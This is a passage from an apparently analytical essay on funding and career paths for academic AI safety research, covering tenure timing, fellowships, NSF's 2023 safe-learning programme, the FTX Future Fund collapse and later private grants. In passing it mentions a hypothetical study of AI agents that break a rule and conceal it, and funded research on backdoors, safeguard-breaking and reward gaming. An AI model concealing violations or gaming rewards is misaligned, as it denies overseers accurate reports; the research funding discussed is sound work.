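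These numbers can be set against Krueger's estimate of ten researchers to three, a ratio of 3.3. Assume, unkindly to academia, that a company's trainees are useful immediately and a professor's students only after six years:

| Discount per decade | Discount over six years | Academia's remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.9 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 5 times | 2.6 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 10 times | 4.0 | 0.8 to 1 |

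Academia loses only at the harshest rate, and counting the useful research PhD students do long before they graduate would help its case further. The table mainly shows that the answer depends heavily on numbers nobody knows well. It also leaves out the possibility that the students finish too late to matter.

By 2026 that possibility looked more serious. According to the notes to an episode of the podcast For Humanity, Krueger thinks there are less than five years left to change course. In *AI is not inevitable*, where he announced Evitable, he wrote that nobody knows how fast progress will be, but that it is unreasonable to count on it stalling. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind a 2025 report that predicted dire outcomes from AI, proposed slowing research down so that superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. The proposal would make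 little sense if the group expected superintelligence to take that long anyway.

An assistant professor who starts in 2026 comes up for tenure in about 2032. By Krueger's own forecast and rule, that is too late for academia to be the clear choice. If governments somehow managed a delay to 2040, that would leave time for the tenure decision and for two generations of British PhD students, or nearly two of American ones. Krueger seems to have acted on the shorter estimate, since he stopped recruiting students and put his effort into campaigning. His case for academia as a platform has held up better than his case for mentoring. In his essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), for example, he introduces himself as both a professor and a chief executive.

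A professor who expects advanced AI to upend research within five years has a reason to redirect the lab now, even if that weakens the tenure case, because a tenure vote in 2032 wouldn't matter much. If the forecast is wrong, the professor will face that vote in an ordinary world with a thin record. Someone who thinks short and long forecasts each have a fair chance of being right could move half the lab to safety and keep the other half publishing, accepting that neither half will do as well as a whole lab would.

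The career risk is worse for students, who can't wait for the result of their professor's tenure vote. They can ask whether a project would still help their CV if the field changed completely in three years.

### What a postdoc has time to prove

A postdoc has no students to support and no grant to renew, so changing topic disrupts fewer people. But postdocs have little time to produce work on the new topic before they apply for faculty jobs. American departments mostly take applications in November and December for jobs that start the following autumn, so someone who begins a two-year postdoc in September 2026 applies in December 2027, with at most 15 months of new work.

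Conference deadlines make the period shorter still. A safety project could go to ICML in January 2027 and, if rejected, to NeurIPS in May, with a decision in September. ICLR's decisions would arrive after the applications had gone in. At a 25% acceptance rate, the chance that the paper gets in on one of these two tries is 44%. With a third year, the same paper could have five tries before the application, and the chance would rise to 76%. (This treats the decisions as independent, which is generous, since a paper with a real flaw will keep meeting reviewers who notice it.)

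For a postdoc who wants to change topic, the length of a contract therefore probably matters more than the salary. They can also finish a paper or two from the old topic, so that they keep publishing while the new work is under review. The hiring committee will want a research plan for the next five years, and a plan on safety looks more convincing if the candidate has already written a good safety paper.

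The host matters too, because a postdoc on someone else's grant has to do the work it funds. If the grant is for computer vision, the postdoc is left with evenings for safety research, and the year or so available before applications amounts to a few months of work on it.

### Fellowships that buy time

Fellowships help because they pay the researcher directly for a chosen topic. The Future of Life Institute's best-known fellowships are named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who funded them. The postdoctoral fellowship pays $80,000 a year in the United States, Britain and Canada, plus up to $10,000 for expenses such as travel and computing. Fellows can renew each year for up to three years. They need a university host and a project aimed at existential risk.

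The $80,000 is about $10,000 above the median for new American computing postdocs, though well below what an AI company pays. A fellow costs a host little, since the fellowship would cover most of the $110,000 a year that the invented lab budgets for its postdoc. A professor unsure about safety could try a project with a Buterin fellow before committing the lab's own money, and the fellow would get a mentor with standing in ordinary machine learning.

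There is also a Buterin fellowship for PhD students, which covers tuition and fees and pays a $40,000 annual stipend in the same countries. It would cover most of the $90,000 a student costs the invented lab and, more importantly, would not end when one of the lab's three-year grants did. The drawback is that the award puts "existential safety" on a CV, which some members of a hiring committee will still dislike.

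By contrast, most early-career fellows in Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme already have faculty posts. Its profiles of Jacob Steinhardt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell describe both as assistant professors working on alignment, which the programme counts among AI's "hard problems". The early-career award has been worth up to about $300,000 over two or three years. That would fund the whole hypothetical lab for less than seven months, or two of its students for 20 months.

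The recognition that comes with an AI2050 fellowship probably helps more than the money. MIT listed the fellowship among Hadfield-Menell's honours when it promoted him, and did the same for Yoon Kim, a language researcher promoted the same day whose work isn't mainly about safety. Because AI2050 covers many AI topics, a committee member who knows nothing about alignment can take the award as a sign that experts think highly of the person. A grant from a donor that funds only safety is a less clear sign. Steinhardt's project, on AI systems that explain how other AI systems behave and fail, would also have made sense to an ordinary interpretability reviewer.

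Early-career fellowships come at an awkward time for an assistant professor who is switching areas, because funders look for evidence of promise in the proposed area and the professor's evidence is in another. The most likely winners are people like the three in the table, who had been working on the subject for years.

### From Harvard to Boston University

After a doctorate at Edinburgh and a postdoc at NYU, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra became a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence. Its fellowships last up to three years and let researchers run their own projects without joining a professor's lab. Saphra then moved to a faculty post at Boston University.

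Saphra didn't switch to safety research, though this looks like a success for the field. Saphra's doctorate was already about how language models change during training, and interest in interpretability grew around that work later. Saphra had a record that language researchers could judge and a topic that safety funders had come to want. A postdoc who enters interpretability in 2026 has only the topic, and competes with many others who noticed the same opportunity.

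About five years passed between the end of the doctorate and the faculty job, longer than a single two-year postdoc. Postdocs have become more common among new computing professors. They give people more time to change topic, but as more people do them, candidates for the same job also have more papers.

The market for those jobs worsened in 2025. In March, Harvard paused faculty and staff hiring and the University of California announced a hiring freeze across its campuses, as both prepared for cuts in federal funding. Such measures usually allow exceptions, and departments still want AI specialists to teach large classes, but a postdoc whose contract ended in 2026 had fewer places to apply.

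Competition was stiff even before that. A few years ago, a Berkeley doctoral student estimated that the department had about 50 AI students in a single year's intake, and that perhaps half would want to be professors if they thought they could. Those 25 or so would compete with similar groups from Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon for openings at the same few departments, and most would have to look elsewhere.

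People in the field disagree about how low-ranked a university a safety researcher should consider. Krueger would have taken a job anywhere in the world at a university in roughly the top 50 to 100, and would have reconsidered academia below that. Others have argued for rich universities with strong mathematics and a weak computer science department, where the only safety professor would have little competition for students who cared about the subject. But the best doctoral applicants, on whom a new lab depends, rarely choose such places. When safety donors had plenty of money, some thought a postdoc at one of the top five universities was better than a tenure-track job far down the rankings. That advice is risky for anyone who wants to stay in academia, because the postdoc ends after a few years and the next job search starts with older papers.

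## The US National Science Foundation's safety programme of 2023

Professors who change topic usually need a new grant before they have results to justify it. In February 2023, NSF opened a call for proposals on safe AI, which looked like a chance to get one. Most of the money went to people who already worked on the safety of robots, vehicles and similar machines. NSF has since archived the programme, and the first labs it funded are running out of money.

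### What applicants had to promise

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million toward it. Open Philanthropy's staff could observe the review and read anonymous reviews, but NSF ran the competition and chose the winners. This probably helped untenured winners, because a tenure committee that might discount money from a safety donor would see the grant as an ordinary federal award.

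NSF posted the call on February 27, 2023, with deadlines on May 26, 2023, and January 16, 2024. A lab new to safety had 88 days to write a proposal for the first deadline, or nearly 11 months to collect early results for the second. Applicants could ask for up to $800,000 over three years for a "foundation" project or up to $1.5 million over four years for a "synergy" project.

Applicants had to describe the parts of their system that learn, define in plain English what "safe" means for the whole system, and state the conditions under which it would be safe. They also needed a method for checking the safety claim and a plan for testing that method. If a proposal lacked any of these, NSF returned it without review. Synergy teams had to experiment on an actual system.

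The invented lab's study of agents that break a rule and hide it shows how demanding this was. Suppose the lab promised that an agent would conceal a violation in fewer than 1% of tasks, then ran its 40 scenarios on an improved agent and found no concealment. It could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 7%, since an agent that conceals violations 7% of the time would still pass 40 independent tests about 5% of the time (0.93⁴⁰ = 0.055). To support the 1% promise, the lab would need about 300 scenarios without concealment, all representative of real use. NSF wanted "rigorous (as opposed to ad-hoc)" tests, and reviewers could fairly have called 40 home-made scenarios ad hoc.

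NSF also would not fund projects that improved safety mainly by making a system more accurate on standard tasks, or research on defending systems against adversaries. Groups that studied adversarial examples could most easily have presented themselves as safety labs, but they would have had to propose a different kind of project.

Other safety topics fitted the programme well. NSF invited work on interpreting the internal logic of models, and its list of undesirable behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what alignment researchers worry about. But NSF's standard review criteria also cover the team's qualifications, which puts a professor who has just changed topic at a disadvantage.

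### Who won

On October 31, 2023, NSF announced 11 projects sharing $10.9 million. Seven mainly concern robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines, two concern general learning methods, and two concern generative AI. In the generative AI projects, researchers at Harvard are seeking mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour, and researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois are developing ways to check and enforce safety constraints on AI that generates output in sequence, as language models do.

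Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Science of Safe AI* on a workshop in Philadelphia that brought together the programme's winners. They wrote that most of the investigators came from three fields: control theory (the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft stable), cyber-physical systems (software that runs physical equipment) and formal methods (proving that software does what its designers specified). The organisers invited researchers in machine-learning theory and language processing to broaden the discussion, which suggests that the programme had brought in few of them.

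The number of winners who had worked on safety before therefore depends on how safety is defined. Most of them probably had if it includes keeping a robot from hitting people, but far fewer had if it means alignment or the inner workings of language models.

Several winners moved only a short way from their existing research. Naira Hovakimyan, a professor of mechanical science at Illinois, won with a colleague who had been a postdoc in the same lab, according to the University of Illinois. Their system switches a machine between controllers to keep it safe. At the University of Pennsylvania, Nikolai Matni and George Pappas planned to test their methods on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue scenario, which their external letter writers would have recognised as robotics. In Mallon (2023), *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, Matni explains that a robot learns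 more about safety from slipping on a patch of oil than from hours of walking on flat ground.

Wisconsin's winning project, on detecting data unlike anything a system saw in training, closely matches the research of Sharon Li, an assistant professor there since 2020. She had won an NSF CAREER award for "safe, adaptive, and long-term beneficial" learning three months before the announcement, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *CS Professor Sharon Li wins NSF CAREER award* (2023). Ming Jin, who won with a Berkeley professor for work on power systems, was also an assistant professor, according to the Sanghani Center's *News featuring Bilgehan Sel*. So people without tenure could win, but these two cases are poor evidence that newcomers to safety research could win.

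A second round followed in 2024. If NSF spent the rest of the $20 million on it, the round had about $9.1 million, enough for nine more projects of the same average size. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* fits the pattern of the first round, with an award of $1,499,417 from August 2024, just under the limit. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, who was not among the 2023 winners, received $400,000 for a project built on control theory and formal methods, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*.

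### How much of a lab an award would pay for

The average first-round project received about $990,000, or $330,000 a year if spread over three years. That is 60% of the invented lab's $550,000 budget. Few labs would have received that much, because six of the 11 projects involved more than one university. Counting each university once per project gives 18 shares, averaging about $606,000 each.

The invented budget also leaves out overhead, but NSF's limits include it. A university that adds 50% to a project's direct costs takes a third of the total. (In practice it takes a little less, because universities usually don't charge overhead on tuition.)

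| Award | Per year | After a third for overhead | Share of the invented lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average project, all to one lab, three years | $330,000 | $220,000 | 40% |
| Largest foundation project, all to one lab, three years | $267,000 | $178,000 | 32% |
| Average university share, three years | $202,000 | $135,000 | 24% |
| Largest synergy project split among three labs, four years | $125,000 | $83,000 | 15% |
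| Augusta University's actual share, three years | $90,000 | $60,000 | 11% |

The last row comes from NSF's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, a project that Augusta shares with the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. Augusta received $270,913 for December 2023 to November 2026, which would not quite pay for one of the invented lab's students after overhead. A lab with a typical share could move one or two students to safety but would still need other grants for everyone else. These awards could more realistically pay for one safety project inside a lab than for moving the whole lab to safety.

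### The price of changing direction

The best evidence on whether targeted funding calls can persuade scientists to switch topics comes from medicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, runs both open competitions and targeted calls. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses NIH records to estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist toward a new topic.

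Myers matched scientists with calls they could have entered, which gave 20.2 million pairs, and checked who applied. Only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application. Software then scored how closely the aims of each call resembled the scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rare shared terms. From this, Myers estimated how much a closer match and a larger pot of money each raised the chance of applying. Comparing the two effects shows how much extra money makes up for a given loss of similarity. Myers also adjusted for the number of rivals each scientist could expect, since attractive calls draw more competition.

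According to an early abstract of the paper, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), scientists needed four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, to change their research by one standard deviation, which is a small change. Myers gives the example of a lab that has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. A monkey trial of a dengue vaccine would be a very similar next project, and a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. The lab would need about four times as much expected funding to prefer the average project.

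Expected funding is the yearly value of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. If the invented lab has a 20% chance of winning an ordinary $600,000 grant over three years, it expects $40,000 a year. To make the switch worthwhile, it would need to expect four times that, or $160,000. The largest foundation project pays $267,000 a year, so the lab would need a 60% chance of winning one. For the largest synergy project, with no partners to share the money, it would need a 43% chance, and federal competitions seldom have success rates that high.

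NIH didn't pay anything close to that premium either. In Myers's comparisons, targeted awards were only about 8% to 22% larger than open ones, so it makes sense that most applicants were already close to the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) puts the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity to a call at roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. Most of the safety programme's winners also seem to have been close to its topic already.

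Getting researchers to change topics probably takes less money in computing. A biomedical lab may have to replace equipment that costs more than $100,000 an item, while a language-processing lab can study deception on the computers it already has. NIH staff also told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in the topics they funded. Scientists may dislike those topics for reasons unrelated to the work of switching, in which case the estimate includes the money needed to overcome that dislike as well as to cover the move. Many students, by contrast, want to work on AI safety. Even so, an assistant professor who moved into it would give up papers and reputation as well as money, and a grant would make up for only some of that.

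### Whether scientists stay after the money ends

Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019) summarises an early draft of Myers's work and reports that many recipients of targeted grants went back to their main interests when the award ended. The grants led to 16% to 24% more publications, but not to better ones. Myers's published abstract doesn't mention scientists returning to old topics and is more positive about targeted grants, so the finding that they returned is less secure than the estimate of the price.

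European evidence also suggests that targeted funding itself does little to change what researchers study. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, from the Research on Research Institute, compared targeted and open grants in Norway and Switzerland. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant focused more on its topic, but across everything the researchers published, the shifts in topic were gradual and about as large as those under open grants.

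Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, had a better comparison because they could also track unsuccessful applicants to Swedish targeted calls. Applicants moved toward the topic of the call more than similar researchers who never applied, but winners and losers moved at about the same rate. Perhaps writing the proposal gave the losers a plan that they carried out with other money, or perhaps only people who already meant to move applied. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to know which explanation is right.

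Evidence from American energy research is more hopeful. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists with a grant moved closer to its topic than similar scientists without one. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an agency that deliberately recruits newcomers to clean energy, and smaller for NSF's general calls. Unlike the Swedish study, this one didn't compare grant winners with rejected applicants, so some of the effect may be the same self-selection. But it suggests that funders have to seek out outsiders if they want them. NSF's safety programme aimed to build a community of researchers, and the one it built came mostly from neighbouring branches of engineering.

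Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features and asked how each grant would change their plans. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. A fourth year of funding is therefore more likely to encourage a tenured professor to try alignment research than an assistant professor, who would still face the tenure vote on the same date.

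### When the first grants run out

Augusta's three-year grant ended on November 30, 2026. A student who joined a project like this in autumn 2023 and takes the median 5.7 years to graduate will finish around mid-2029, about two and a half years after the grant ended. Supporting a student for that period costs about $225,000 at the hypothetical lab's rates. NSF usually lets a university extend a grant's end date by a year, but without adding money.

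The labs cannot renew under the same call. NSF accepted proposals at only two deadlines, and its archived page for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* lists no replacement. The labs have to enter the agency's general competitions, where a safety proposal competes with every other kind of machine-learning research. The rules on reporting earlier results now help them, though, because a lab that used its award well can submit safety papers as evidence that it should do more safety research, which it couldn't have done in 2023. If it went back to its old topic, it would again start with weak evidence.

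NSF's total budget is a bigger worry. The administration's request for 2027 would cut it by about 55%. Congress rejected a cut of more than half for 2026, and if it does so again, success rates may hardly change. But a professor deciding whether to admit another student can't know what Congress will do.

Grants already awarded have also become less secure. NSF cancelled more than a thousand in spring 2025, many on diversity or misinformation. It also cancelled grants at Harvard and suspended about 300 at UCLA, and both universities had won safety awards. Federal judges ruled against the actions at both universities within months, but a lab still has to pay its students in the meantime. At NIH, which has better counts, the government terminated 2,291 grants and froze 1,534 more between February and August 2025, according to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH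 grant cuts*. The cuts disproportionately affected early-career researchers. A safety lab could lose a grant for reasons unrelated to its topic, and an untenured professor has the least time to replace it.

### Which words to use

Federal language about AI has changed since the call. When NSF announced money for AI test beds, it tied them to President Biden's October 2023 order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the White House called for investment in AI interpretability, control and robustness in its AI Action Plan, and gave NSF a part in the work.

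All three are kinds of AI safety research, so the change affects the wording of proposals more than which projects qualify. An interpretability lab can now cite a federal priority without mentioning safety. The term "control" is especially convenient because it covers both control theory, which many of the 2023 winners already practised, and methods for limiting the damage a badly behaved AI agent could do.

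The word "safety" hasn't become disqualifying either. Cornell researchers won a grant from a general NSF programme for *Controlling Generative Models*, and they say in the abstract that they will advance the field of AI safety. NSF also gave a CAREER award to Chenguang Wang at UC Santa Cruz for a project with "Safety-Aware" in its title. The award numbers suggest that both proposals were submitted in the 2025 fiscal year, so at least one probably went in after the change of administration. Two awards are little evidence of how many similar proposals failed. A lab head could ask an NSF programme officer which words reviewers respond to, which is free and normal practice.

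Alur and colleagues argue more broadly that the federal government should fund academic safety research because companies give safety a lower priority, as it is hard to turn into revenue. Researchers who hope to receive that money have an interest in making this argument, and companies do employ many safety researchers. But the argument is strongest for work that no company would pay for, such as general methods for proving that a learning system stays within limits, and most of the 2023 winners do this kind of work.

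### What a lab can apply for next

An assistant professor's best option is usually a CAREER award, which lasts five years, long enough to cover most of a doctorate. The University of Arizona reports that Xiaolong Ma won $500,000 to create safety protocols for generative AI. That is $100,000 a year before overhead, enough to fund a little over one student in the hypothetical lab. Nobody can win the award twice, so past winners such as Sharon Li no longer have this option.

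The 2023 call excluded labs that work on attacks, but they can seek NSF funding for security research. NSF's *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, for example, funds Fanxin Kong, a tenure-track assistant professor, to find security risks in vehicles that use machine learning. NSF lists the award to Notre Dame at $594,777. Much the same research could count as security or as safety, and security is probably the better choice for a lab with results on adversarial examples.

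A language-processing lab has more choices than it did under the targeted call. Besides general grants like Cornell's, NSF has paid for shared tools to test the safety of language models, and it supports work on making models and AI agents resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. An award to Northeastern University pays for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which, according to NSF, lets outside researchers study the internal workings of very large models. An interpretability group that uses it might need less than the $80,000 that the invented lab spends on computing.

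Private programmes are the other source of funding. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists projects on whether models' written reasoning is faithful and on how to stop models from gaming their rewards. Such work would have been hard to fund under NSF's 2023 programme, which required precise safety guarantees. Schmidt Sciences has also funded Sharon Li, so the same lab can receive both an NSF safety award and private safety funding.

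A lab would need roughly a CAREER award and an ordinary $600,000 grant to replace the $330,000 a year of an average first-round project, and it would have to write both proposals well before the old money ran out. NSF aims to decide within six months, so a lab whose grant ends in November would need to apply by that spring at the latest, or a year earlier if it wants time for a second attempt. In a three-year grant, that earlier date falls about 18 months after the start, when a lab that has just changed topic may have one accepted safety paper or none.

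## Private funders: the FTX collapse and the money that followed

A lab whose federal grant is about to end can also turn to private donors, who decide faster and have paid for much of the academic work on AI safety. But private funding can stop suddenly. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, its Future Fund stopped paying within days, and some of the students and professors it had promised money to never got it. Most of what is known about these cases comes from news reports and a few recipients, so we know more about what can go wrong than about how often it did.

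### What the Future Fund promised

The Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It opened in February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to an update from the FTX Future Fund (2022). Of these, 76 worth about $20 million were for AI. NSF's safety programme later offered the same amount over two years, so the Future Fund was spending on AI about six times as fast. However, much of the Future Fund's money went to nonprofits and individuals.

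Researchers could get this money in two main ways. The first was an open call, which gave people three weeks to apply. More than 1,700 did, and 69 won. One winner was Lionel Levine, a Cornell mathematician known for work on probability and combinatorics. He received $1.5 million to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators, enough to run the invented lab for about two years and nine months. Few federal panels would have offered that much to someone so new to the field.

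The second way to get money was to know someone who could give it out. The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend on projects they believed in, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. They made 60 of the 76 AI grants. One grant paid $42,600 toward a researcher's salary and computing for alignment work, and another funded $50,000 in prizes for a NeurIPS contest on detecting hidden triggers in neural networks. A professor who knew one of these people could have money within a week, but other professors had little chance of it after the open call closed, because the fund had no plans to hold another soon.

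### Grants that never arrived

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably not honour many of its grants. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023), a Reuters report, identified at least 20 researchers at leading universities, including Cornell, Princeton, Brown and Cambridge, whose announced grants exceeded $100,000 each. The fund had announced more than $13 million in total for university-linked projects. These figures cover every subject the fund supported, and it is unclear how much of the money the universities received.

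Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, expecting $158,000 from the Future Fund. The money hadn't come by November, and his college gave him until January 31 to find another source. When he couldn't, he asked to put his place on hold and left the next day.

Even if FTX had survived, Kettnaker's $158,000 grant would have lasted only about two years and ten months of an expected four-year doctorate, because his fees and stipend came to about £45,000 a year. A student in an established lab could have moved to another grant or taught for the department while the supervisor looked for money. Kettnaker had his own grant, which gives a student freedom to choose a topic but leaves nobody else responsible for finding more money.

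Levine found other support. Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* records $342,645 for his work on alignment and safety, less than a quarter of what FTX had promised. The Open Philanthropy money would pay for one of the invented lab's students for almost four years.

### Whether recipients had to pay it back

People who had already received their money risked having to return it. American bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a company recover some of the payments it made shortly before it failed. Payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing (for FTX, after about August 13, 2022) are the easiest to recover. The FTX estate could also challenge earlier payments, and it had two years to file its claims.

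In February 2023 FTX asked people who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month, and said it might take legal action against those who refused. The request didn't mention the Future Fund. A bankruptcy lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him, and that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand. Many planned to wait.

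It is hard for a lab to wait to learn whether it must return a grant. If the professor spends the money on a student's stipend, the university may later have to repay it from other funds. If the professor sets it aside, the student immediately needs another source of pay. A lawyer's comment on *Process for returning FTX funds announced* warned that the estate might ask for returned money a second time, and advised recipients to consult a bankruptcy lawyer and get a written release from further claims before returning it.

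Large institutions mostly returned the money. Stanford agreed to give back all of its FTX gifts, about $5.5 million by the estate's count (Pollard and Randles, 2023, *Stanford University will return 'entirety' of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million*). The gifts dated from November 2021 to May 2022, outside the 90-day window before FTX's bankruptcy, and Stanford said they were largely for pandemic work. The estate was suing Bankman-Fried's parents, who had both taught at Stanford's law school, which gave the university an unusual reason to settle quickly. Effective Ventures, a charity that ran several projects in the same philanthropic circle, agreed to hand over more than $22.5 million (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*), everything it had received from FTX in 2022. In the court motion on that deal, the estate said it would have been uneconomical to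 sue many of the smaller groups and people the charity had passed money to.

The FTX estate seems to have left small recipients alone. The two-year limit on its lawsuits ran out in November 2024, and *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* concluded that anyone the estate had not sued by then, and who had not agreed to extend the deadline, should be safe. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a freelance researcher who had received $33,000 describes emailing the estate for months to return the unspent fifth, getting no reply, and then planning to donate it to a food charity. The legal threat to an ordinary grantee turned out to be small, but nobody could know that for two years, which is about a third of an American computer science doctorate.

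### Why another donor could not simply step in

Few other donors paid for this work. The largest, Open Philanthropy, gets its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. As FTX was failing, Open Philanthropy announced that it was pausing most new commitments on AI risk for about a month and would have to fund a smaller share of proposals. It said that more projects were now competing for its support and that its assets had fallen over the past year, partly because the share price of Facebook's parent company, Meta, had dropped. It honoured its existing commitments, so labs it already funded were much better off than those still waiting for an answer.

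Open Philanthropy also invited the fund's stranded grantees to apply, including people who had never been paid and people who wanted to set their FTX money aside. They could submit their old proposals, but Open Philanthropy judged these by its usual standard and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It also declined to insure anyone against having to repay FTX. Apart from its grants to organisations, it eventually spent $753,162 on helping individuals move on to other work, about eight years of pay and tuition for one student in the hypothetical lab.

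If a donor has a 10% chance of stopping in any given year, the chance that it is still paying after 5.7 years, the median length of a computer science doctorate, is about 55% (0.9^5.7). A lab with two such donors would have a 1% chance of losing both in the same year if their fortunes were unrelated. The risk is higher when their fortunes are linked, as they were in 2022, when cryptocurrency and technology shares fell together. A lab with one private donor and one federal grant is therefore probably safer than a lab funded by two technology billionaires, even if the second has more money.

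Some people also feared lasting damage to the field's reputation. Many of its donors and researchers had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, and Bankman-Fried was the movement's best-known donor. Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, warned that disillusionment with the movement could put off talented students. That doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and safety became a mainstream topic. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold over three years. The connection to Bankman-Fried may still have hurt individual professors, since a sceptical colleague on a tenure committee could now associate the subject with a fraud.

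### Private and federal terms compared

The two kinds of funding suit different stages of a pivot. The entries for private donors below describe common practice, but individual awards vary a lot.

| | Ordinary NSF grant | Private safety grant |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a decision | About six months | Days to a few months |
| Overhead | Often 50% or more of direct costs | Often limited to 10–15% |
| Length | Three years, or five for a CAREER award | One to three years |
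| Renewal | Open competition under published rules | The donor's choice |
| Weight in a tenure file | High, and familiar to everyone | Depends on the donor and on the letter writers |

The speed of private grants helps most just after a professor changes topic, when the money can pay for the first experiments and the professor can then put the results in a federal proposal.

Lower overhead also leaves the lab more of each private dollar. At a 50% rate, a $600,000 award leaves the lab $400,000, or about four and a half student-years at the invented lab's rate. At 10%, the lab gets about $545,000, or six student-years. The university then recovers less of its costs for heating the building and running the accounts office. Some departments limit how many low-overhead awards they will accept, or ask the professor to cover part of the difference, so the lab may not get the whole gain.

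Renewal is harder to compare between the NSF and private donors. An NSF applicant is unlikely to succeed but knows the rules, and can ask for the reviews and try again. A private donor who likes a lab can renew without any competition, as Open Philanthropy did for Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley, but can also lose interest without giving a reason. Renewal also depends on the donor's finances, and a grantee can do little about that except ask for payment in advance. The FTX estate seems not to have pursued small recipients for money they had already received, but grants that were promised and still unpaid were worthless by the end of 2022.

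A private grant is weaker evidence for tenure because fewer people know how it was awarded. A department knows that a CAREER award has passed review by a panel of scientists. It can't easily tell whether a safety donor consulted outside experts or let one staff member approve the grant after a phone call. Universities also record some private money as gifts, which may not appear on the list of research grants that a tenure committee sees. An assistant professor can fix part of the problem by asking the donor for a short description of how it chose its grantees. Papers funded by private grants count as usual.

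### Faster and larger calls after 2022

In December 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million program partly funded by Eric Schmidt. It was named after the company's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the February 2024 deadline. Applicants needed no earlier work on alignment, so a lab about to pivot avoided the biggest obstacle it would face in the federal system. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, split equally between a stipend and research costs.

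The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team the same month. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI had already chosen the grant winners by then, and many later papers thank the programme for its support, so the labs didn't suffer what Kettnaker did. But OpenAI didn't run a second round. A student hired on a one-year award in spring 2024 needed new funding by spring 2025, and most of the people at OpenAI who had picked the project had left.

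Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the five people who signed the Future Fund's resignation statement, later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team and left the company in April 2024. The same small circle had staffed two of the fastest sources of safety funding, and both closed within about two years of opening.

Schmidt Sciences has been steadier. In early 2025 it gave $10 million to 27 projects on the science of AI safety. That is about $370,000 each, enough to support two of the invented lab's students for two years. It limits overhead to 10%. Its 2026 call offered much larger grants, with one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million or more, for projects lasting one to three years. A grant from the upper tier could pay for a whole lab, though a group without safety papers is unlikely to win one.

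The largest call came from Open Philanthropy, which in February 2025 set out to spend roughly $40 million in five months on technical safety research across 21 areas. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving later that year. Applicants began with a 300-word statement of interest and could ask for anything from credits to run a commercial model to the start-up costs of a new professor's lab. The areas included backdoors, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of whether models hide misbehaviour. NSF's 2023 programme had ruled out research on defending systems against adversaries, so if a group had spent years on adversarial examples, its work would have suited the private call far better. The invented lab's concealment study would fit it almost exactly.

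Open Philanthropy's academic grants in earlier years were often small. Alongside Levine's award, it lists $596,200 over two years for a Yale project on how persuasive language models are, $133,402 for a project at Santa Barbara, and $74,132 for a Minnesota group building tests of legal skill. Of these three, only the Yale grant would fund three students in the invented lab for two years. Most grants of this kind let a professor try a safety project without changing the rest of the lab's work.

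#### What companies offer

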